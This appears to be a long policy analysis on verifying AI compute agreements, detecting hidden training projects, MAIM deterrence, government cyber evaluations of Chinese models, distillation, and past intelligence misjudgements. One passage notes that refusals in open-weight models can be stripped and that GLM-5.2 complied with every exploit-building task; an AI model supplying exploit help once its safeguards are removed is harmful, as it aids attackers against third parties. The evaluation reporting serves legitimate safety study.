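A supplement to the scenario estimates how much compute China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, if it began a year before the agreement. The estimate is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that American officials carry out the plan competently. The group says its members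 had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

At the Omaha site's present efficiency, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,800 MW, twelve times as much as the 100,000-chip cluster. That much power use seems very hard to hide in one place, so a project of this size would presumably have to use many sites.

Training one model across many sites used to be impractical because the chips must constantly exchange results. In early 2025 Google DeepMind researchers reported a method that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold for models with billions of parameters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that such methods undermine policies that rely on watching large data centres. The best models are far larger than those DeepMind tested, so the result doesn't show that a state could train one this way. Scher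 and Thiergart still think monitors may need to cover sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

How long a hidden project would take matters as much as its size. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. The group calculates that a cheating state with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A project with so few chips can run far fewer experiments than the rest of the world.

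The calculation depends heavily on algorithms. If researchers elsewhere find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, and the method leaks, the hidden project gains as much as it would from having ten times the chips. According to the blog post, once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and an agreement of this kind would no longer work.

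Both estimates are for a scenario in which the two countries open their chip factories to auditors. An agency today has to estimate a rival's chip holdings without such audits.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a particular state has a hidden project. Their detection system raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a project exists and in 10% of cases where none does. These numbers are invented, but an 80% detection rate would be good for a difficult target.

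Now imagine 1,000 states in the same position. Fifty of them have a project, and the system raises an alarm for 40 of those. It also raises a false alarm for 95 of the 950 states that have none. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real:

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The alarm raises the probability that a state has a project from 5% to about 30%. The system gives no alarm for the other 865 states, ten of which have a project, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 1%.

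Silence is this reassuring only if the system works as well as analysts believe. If good concealment cuts the detection rate from 80% to 20%, silence lowers the probability of a hidden project only from 5% to 4.5%. An agency could truthfully report that it has found nothing, and a minister who assumed the 80% rate would greatly underestimate the risk.

Agencies rarely check just one place. If analysts screened 50 unrelated sites, each with a 5% chance of hosting a hidden project, they could expect about seven alarms, of which two would be real. They are more likely to be looking for one project that could be in any of 50 buildings in the same country. If the chance that the project exists is still 5%, each building has only a 0.1% chance of housing it.

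With 50 buildings to screen, the system will raise about five false alarms even if the state is hiding nothing. The chance of at least one alarm is 99.5% without a hidden project and 99.9% with one. A report that "analysts have flagged a suspicious site" therefore barely changes the probability of a hidden project from its initial 5%. Any particular flagged building has about a 0.8% chance of containing the project.

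Analysts can improve on this by checking the flagged buildings in other ways. With these error rates, each further alarm multiplies the odds that a building houses a hidden project by eight. A second alarm brings the probability to 6%, a third to 34% and a fourth to 80%. These figures hold only if the methods make their mistakes independently. A factory with a large power supply and big cooling towers could fool both a satellite analyst and someone reading grid data. An intercepted message or a source inside the building would be a better second check.

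The number of false alarms grows with the area searched. A false-alarm rate of 10% would produce roughly 30 to 130 false alarms across the world's 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 1,000 to 3,000 for the smallest size category in the table.

Civilians could help reduce the error rates. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation. It also recommends that CAISI and industry lead a consortium that would build verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Engineers could measure false alarms openly at such sites because they would already know what is inside. They would still have to guess how well the methods work against people trying to hide a project.

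### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*).

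Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the first state to build superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, so its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. The rivals would not wait for it to succeed. They could disrupt it with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage would be relatively easy. A government that expects an attack has less reason to start racing for superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

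Under MAIM, a state must act before its rival succeeds, so it has to know how far the rival has got, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, similarly doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

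MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the red lines for AI development as unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Copies of a model and the researchers' knowledge can both survive an attack on a data centre. If an attack would delay a rival by only a few months, the threat of one is a much weaker deterrent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage even if no one had written a doctrine for it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want measures to make the situation more stable. MIRI agrees that states can't be expected to stay passive, but thinks MAIM in its present form would not reliably deter them.

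Defenders of MAIM can also argue that deterrence doesn't require certain detection. A government with a 60% chance of being caught may well decide against a secret project if the penalty is losing its data centres.

But in the example above, a state that attacked after a single alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time. A government that expects to be attacked even if it follows the rules has less reason to hold back and more reason to move its work somewhere harder to find. A threat meant to prevent hidden projects could therefore lead to more of them if it is based on poor intelligence.

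Arnold's objection seems right about secret projects. MAIM is more plausible for the huge commercial clusters where companies now train their best models, because rivals already know where many of these clusters are. An agency would still have to find out what the newest model there can do and how soon its successor will be ready, and overhead images of the buildings won't help much with either.

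## Estimating how capable a foreign AI system is

Outsiders can judge a foreign model well if they can run it themselves. When its maker has published the weights, testers download them and give the model thousands of tasks on their own servers. When the company offers the model only as an online service, testers can still send it tasks, but the company controls the conditions. When the company has released nothing, analysts estimate the model's abilities from the resources used to build it and from leaks.

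### Models that anyone can download

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

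In December 2025 CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On one mathematics test Kimi beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI called Kimi's gains over DeepSeek V3.1 modest, particularly in cyber. That description fits the Cybench results, where the two Chinese models tied, but on CVE-Bench, the other cyber test, Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%.

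CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. For both models, the testers used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check for errors. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
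| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
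| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 |

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the company held back the model's weights for two weeks to work on its safety controls. This is presumably the model that the House Homeland Security Committee discussed in November under the company's former name, Zhipu. The committee wrote that NIST had identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and that an American developer had found it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview of five months earlier at building complete exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

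### From a score gap to a lag in months

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from human exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The evaluators estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the scores of 35 models. They then put ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro gets 800 points and GPT-5.5 gets 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

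To convert this into months, the evaluators looked for an older American model about as capable as V4 Pro. They found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so V4 Pro's lag is about eight months. The statistical error is less than a month either way. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 999 points, so the best American models gained about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5, or about 33 a month, and V4 Pro's margin of error is 28 points.

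The choice of benchmarks matters much more. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro performs about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but trails it by 14 to 17 points in hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. All the models score above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests can barely separate them any more.

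Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own cyber tests on both Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests used 70 short tasks and several "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step.

| Model | Tests | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
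| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
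| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Even CAISI's own figures are hard to compare. Outside cyber, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about two points on every test they share. Yet CAISI matches V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. GLM-5.2 is better at hacking, but CAISI's published tests for it also leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly. Some of the apparent progress between April and June may therefore come from the change of tests.

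The Decoder based its headline, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, on the V4 Pro evaluation. An eight-month lag measured at one date can't show that the gap is growing, and CAISI describes eight months as the usual American lead.

A lag also doesn't measure how long a company needs to catch up. At 33 points a month, DeepSeek would take 14 months to reach GPT-5.5's present level. At the pace of the American frontier, which rose by 261 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, it would take three and a half months.

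### Objections to the published scores

Outsiders can't check some of the tests that count most against the Chinese models. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used. This is reasonable, because a developer could train a model on published tasks and inflate its score. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But it had to decide how to weight them, and it gives each field the same weight, so in V4 Pro's published results one abstract-reasoning test counts as much as three mathematics tests together.

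Testers may also fail to get an unfamiliar model to perform at its best. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for such tests. UK AISI thinks its own results slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did little to tune its test setup to them.

The comparison usually gives each model the same amount of text to work with, regardless of price. At list prices, a long run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model. CAISI's own cost comparison used GPT-5.4 mini, which is cheaper than Opus 4.6. V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

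For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the leading American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The public gets versions with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A criminal might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger American model that refuses, a difference that is not reflected in estimates of how many months GLM-5.2 lags behind.

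CAISI's official duties also include defending American technology abroad, so readers have some reason to suspect its comparisons with Chinese models. The best evidence against that suspicion is that UK AISI, using its own short tasks, matched GLM-5.2's cyber capability to that of the same American model as CAISI did.

### Models behind an online service

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so the testers presumably had to use a hosted version. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. That estimate therefore has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

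On that benchmark, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average result. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so an attacker would be less likely to succeed against a well-run company.

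A company that hosts its own model can also see who is testing it, and could block the testers, add filters or quietly give them a different version. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights itself, and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

For an unreleased model, analysts can start with the company's best public model and add the progress it has probably made since. If the company improves as fast as the American frontier did after GPT-5, six months of work would add about 200 points and triple the odds of solving a given task. The company may instead have made no progress, or have found a method nobody else knows.

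Analysts can also estimate capability from compute. Suppose they know that a company ran 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the whole cluster could do about 8 × 10^26. But perhaps only 20 to 80% of the chips worked on the new model, at 30 to 50% of their top speed. Training would then have used between 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations. If the company's training methods could also be three times more or less efficient than its rivals', the range in effective compute is about sixtyfold. Analysts could rule out a very large training run with this method, but they could hardly tell a good model from an excellent one.

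Partial inside information can narrow the range of estimates. An intercepted table of test scores would be valuable, but analysts would have to find out which tests the company chose and whether the model had been trained on them. DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks made V4 Pro look six months more advanced than CAISI's selection did. Internal scores might be less inflated than published ones because staff aren't trying to impress customers, although they may still want to impress their director.

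### "Likely" and "confidence"

US intelligence analysts have to express such estimates in standard terms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) gives each term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
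| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The terms analysts use for probability cover wide ranges. Analysts would call a 40% chance of a dangerous foreign hacking model "unlikely", and a busy minister might not read past that word.

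Confidence is separate from likelihood, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. An assessment of an unreleased model might read: "The company very likely has a model that is better at hacking than its newest public one. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because two sources agree, but neither has seen the test results." Analysts must also state the assumptions behind the judgement, consider other explanations and explain any change from earlier assessments.

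The directive has never defined high, moderate or low confidence. In a 2019 paper that the government later released, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies used different criteria. Most products seemed to use "moderate" by default, and senior readers confused confidence with likelihood. The two are hard to separate in practice, because weak evidence should both lower confidence and move the probability away from the extremes. The paper calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then claim only low confidence.

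Civilian testers use some of the same probability words as intelligence analysts, but without the analysts' rules for what those words mean. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, but gave no range for the word. An intelligence analyst would read it as a 55 to 80% chance, though CAISI may have meant something stronger.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

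Estimates of China's unreleased models depend partly on how much their makers rely on distillation. A company that trains its models mainly on the answers of American models will find it hard to overtake those models, and would slow down if it lost access to them. A company with strong methods of its own could have unreleased models that are much better than its public ones.

Chinese developers do distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked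 to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a paper on six Chinese companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers and proxies, shared bulk subscriptions among developers, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked them.

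The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and said it significantly cut the time and money the companies needed. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. If they used "likely" as the directive defines it, they saw a 20 to 45% chance that the government was unaware. They gave no likelihood for the claim about strategy.

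The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their report on 20 November, which found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), which all use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an Airbnb assistant, built on Qwen, that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. These companies can explain why they chose a model, but they have no inside knowledge of how Alibaba trained Qwen.

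The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner drew on classified briefings, conversations with American AI developers and the September advisory for their report, and put some material in a classified annex. Because the report used the advisory, a reader who treats the two as separate confirmations counts some of the evidence twice.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and China's commerce ministry replied in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

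Distillation can be central to a company's strategy without being the main reason for its progress. The advisory's figures show how much text the companies took, but its effect on their models is harder to work out. A few billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. But developers can use a small number of excellent answers late in training to teach a particular skill, as the Shanghai researchers tried to do with 10,750 examples.

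The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could do this for their own best models, but outsiders can watch what happens when American companies make distillation harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios predicted in an April memo that models built on such "fragile foundations" would prove unreliable as detection improved. By mid-2026, however, the gap in UK AISI's cyber tests had narrowed. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the Chinese companies may have got round the new defences.

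Anthropic never opened Mythos Preview to the general public, so Chinese companies had few chances to copy its answers. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. If Zhipu's latest model matched Mythos Preview within five months, Zhipu either learned from newer American models or did much of the work itself.

Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies time and money, but nobody has published a measurement of how much of their progress it explains. The public evidence therefore better supports calling it one factor among several than calling it the main reason. The official who spoke to Reuters may have seen better evidence that is secret.

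## Honest errors: threats missed and threats inflated

Intelligence agencies have badly misjudged foreign weapons programmes even when nobody was trying to slant the answer. They missed some threats and exaggerated others.

Analysts often assume that a rival works the way they would, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. Someone who knows how many chips OpenAI needed for a model may assume that a Chinese company needs as many. Analysts also tend to keep looking where they have looked before. A team that follows China's largest technology companies may pay little attention to a laboratory owned by a hedge fund.

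The target may deceive analysts by hiding a programme inside ordinary civilian work or by boasting about weapons it doesn't have. Analysts may then take a lack of reports as proof that no programme exists, or as proof that it is well hidden. These mistakes are more likely when few people in the agency understand the technology.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated their view that mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Burr (2009) found in declassified documents that they gave the 1953 date again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

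In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) explains that the analysts relied heavily on evidence about uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2% uranium. Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of processing equipment, and the analysts believed these measures were working.

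They also based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb two years and seven months after starting theirs. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

The analysts had evidence that pointed to a much larger programme. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Chemists could use the pure metal to extract uranium from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The analysts worked out that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but decided that Soviet ore reserves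 could not support this. They trusted pre-war geological surveys and did not know about usable deposits in the Urals.

Most of these analysts were physicists and engineers from the American bomb project, so they understood the technology. Steury suggests that they were used to hard data and uncomfortable with reports from secret sources. They also did not account for the help Soviet scientists got from published American work, spies, and knowing that a bomb could be built. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

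Analysts now use chips to estimate China's progress in AI much as they used uranium in 1947 to estimate Soviet progress towards a bomb. Chips are scarce, Western governments restrict their export, and analysts can count them. An analyst who assumes the restrictions are working may dismiss signs that a Chinese laboratory is further ahead than its chips should allow. That laboratory also benefits from published research and from knowing that a method works. Scarcity is an even less reliable guide for AI than it was for the bomb, because better algorithms can greatly reduce the number of chips a model needs.

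Physical evidence quickly corrected the atomic error. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. AI analysts usually lack such physical evidence, so an estimate of an unreleased model could stay wrong for much longer.

### Germ weapons in civilian laboratories

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet leadership signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but began a large expansion of its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation.

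*Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Western agencies stopped paying attention to biological weapons. Governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and people who understood the science changed jobs or retired. Officials had also come to believe that biological weapons were uncontrollable and not very useful. Meanwhile, Biopreparat grew to 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and genuine civilian work made up little more than 15% of activity at any site.

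American analysts did get some things right. At least 68 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, according to the National Security Archive. The *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department has since published, correctly blamed an accident at a military site and gave a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented because it thought the evidence showed only that the site held stocks.

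But the agencies had long suspected that site. They knew much less about the civilian network until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. He revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British analysts had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Some experts then overestimated what the Soviets had achieved. Davis wrote, in connection with the SS-18, that missiles with plague warheads were ready for launch before 1985. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas later concluded that the Soviets never completed or tested a germ warhead for the SS-18. Even that conclusion relies largely on interviews, because the Soviet records are still secret. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program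 and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions.

Soviet leaders made a mirror-imaging error of their own. According to Davis, they could not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up their biological weapons. American agencies had made this worse in the late 1960s by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret programme. If an AI company or a government says today that it is limiting its AI development, rivals may assume it is lying.

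The lessons of civilian cover apply only partly to AI. A state that wants a model for cyberattacks can get one from a company that really does serve paying customers, so it hardly needs a cover story. Analysts who look for a separate weapons laboratory may find nothing because there isn't one. But AI companies release products that outsiders can test, whereas Biopreparat never released its weapons research. A state can build frontier models without breaking any treaty, so proof that it is doing so would be much less of a revelation than proof of a germ weapons programme.

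### The missile gap

Around 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In February 1960 the US agencies estimated that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's published text of the *National Intelligence Estimate*. The agencies disagreed with one another. The table shows the forecasts they made later in 1960, as recorded in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

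| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet long-range missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which they called a "sharp downward revision" (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). A later estimate, also published by the State Department, gives only four launchers for the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM. Even the Army and Navy had estimated at least twice that number for 1961.

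In a further *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960, the analysts admitted that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. They were estimating what Soviet industry could build, and the Soviets had chosen to build far less. The failure to find launchers could have meant that there were hardly any, but the Soviet Union was large and secretive, so it was also plausible that the analysts had not looked in the right places.

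Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the overestimate more believable by falsely boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The CIA argued in *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency blamed the impression that Soviet rocket tests and space flights had made on everyone from analysts to the public.

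By September 1961 the agencies had positively identified missile bases for the first time, and satellites soon let them count launchers. A review also strongly supported their earlier figures for medium-range missiles, so they had mainly been wrong about ICBMs.

An AI analyst who knows only how many chips a company owns is in a similar position to the missile analysts of 1960. The company could have used all the chips to train one enormous model, or to serve customers. Published test scores can also impress people much as Soviet rocket launches did. Analysts can use satellites to correct an estimate of a rival's data centres, but not of its best model, so an inflated estimate of the model may last longer than the missile gap did.

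### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 the US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found some old shells but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s and had not restarted the nuclear programme.

The agencies had reasons to distrust Iraq. Davis reports that it had made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,000 litres of anthrax spores, partly with equipment from civilian plants. Iraq said it had destroyed everything in 1991, but UN inspectors believed it had preserved its capability until at least 1995. Davis wrote in 1999 that the inspectors had "no confidence" that Iraq had given up. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had little new evidence, so they relied on what they knew of Iraq's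 past behaviour.

Agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, refer to "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish one kind of mistake and an agency responds by making more of the opposite kind. That may have happened with Iraq, although some people also blame pressure from policymakers for the 2002 estimate.

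Much of the biological case against Iraq came from a defector code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not questioned itself before the war. He had invented his story about mobile germ laboratories, whereas an earlier defector had been right about Biopreparat. In the nuclear case, the CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy understood the technology and rightly disagreed, but their view did not prevail.

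A state accused of having a secret AI model would find it even harder than Iraq did to prove its innocence. Iraq could at least have shown inspectors the remains of a factory, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file, so analysts who demand such proof will never be satisfied. The lesson about the tubes applies more directly. If CAISI's engineers think an agency has misread a leaked test score, the people who read the agency's assessment should be told about the disagreement.

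### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a hedge fund's laboratory, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that agencies could have been better prepared. In 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded, Chinese media were already publishing admiring profiles that described its aim of building general AI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. Its home city, Hangzhou, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. SemiAnalysis, a research company, had written about DeepSeek several times.

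These signs look clearer now than they would have then. China had well over a hundred large language models by the end of 2023, and many of their makers had admiring profiles, new offices and help from a local government. An analyst who raised an alarm about them all would have been wrong about nearly every one. SemiAnalysis' articles were better evidence because they dealt with DeepSeek's technical work. The price war that DeepSeek set off among Chinese AI companies in May 2024 with an earlier model, V2, was also better evidence. The strongest argument is therefore that analysts should have noticed DeepSeek during 2024, not in the year it started.

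The public also doesn't know what the agencies missed. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies issued no warning after this. But an agency may have written a warning that senior officials never read, and it would still be classified.

The article gives a practical reason why agencies might have been slow. It says their staff must clear "onerous" bureaucratic hurdles before approaching American companies, because the agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. A machine-learning engineer in California could probably have explained the importance of DeepSeek's papers in an afternoon. If analysts cannot easily ask outside engineers, they have to rely on the few experts in their own agency.

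Hannas and colleagues argue more broadly that Chinese organisations may have routes to general AI other than ever-larger language models. State-backed institutes in Wuhan, for example, are trying AI that learns by acting in a real or simulated environment. An agency that watches only the largest computing clusters could miss their progress. However, the leading models of 2026 still come from scaling up language models, so moving many analysts away from tracking that approach would be unwise.

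### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

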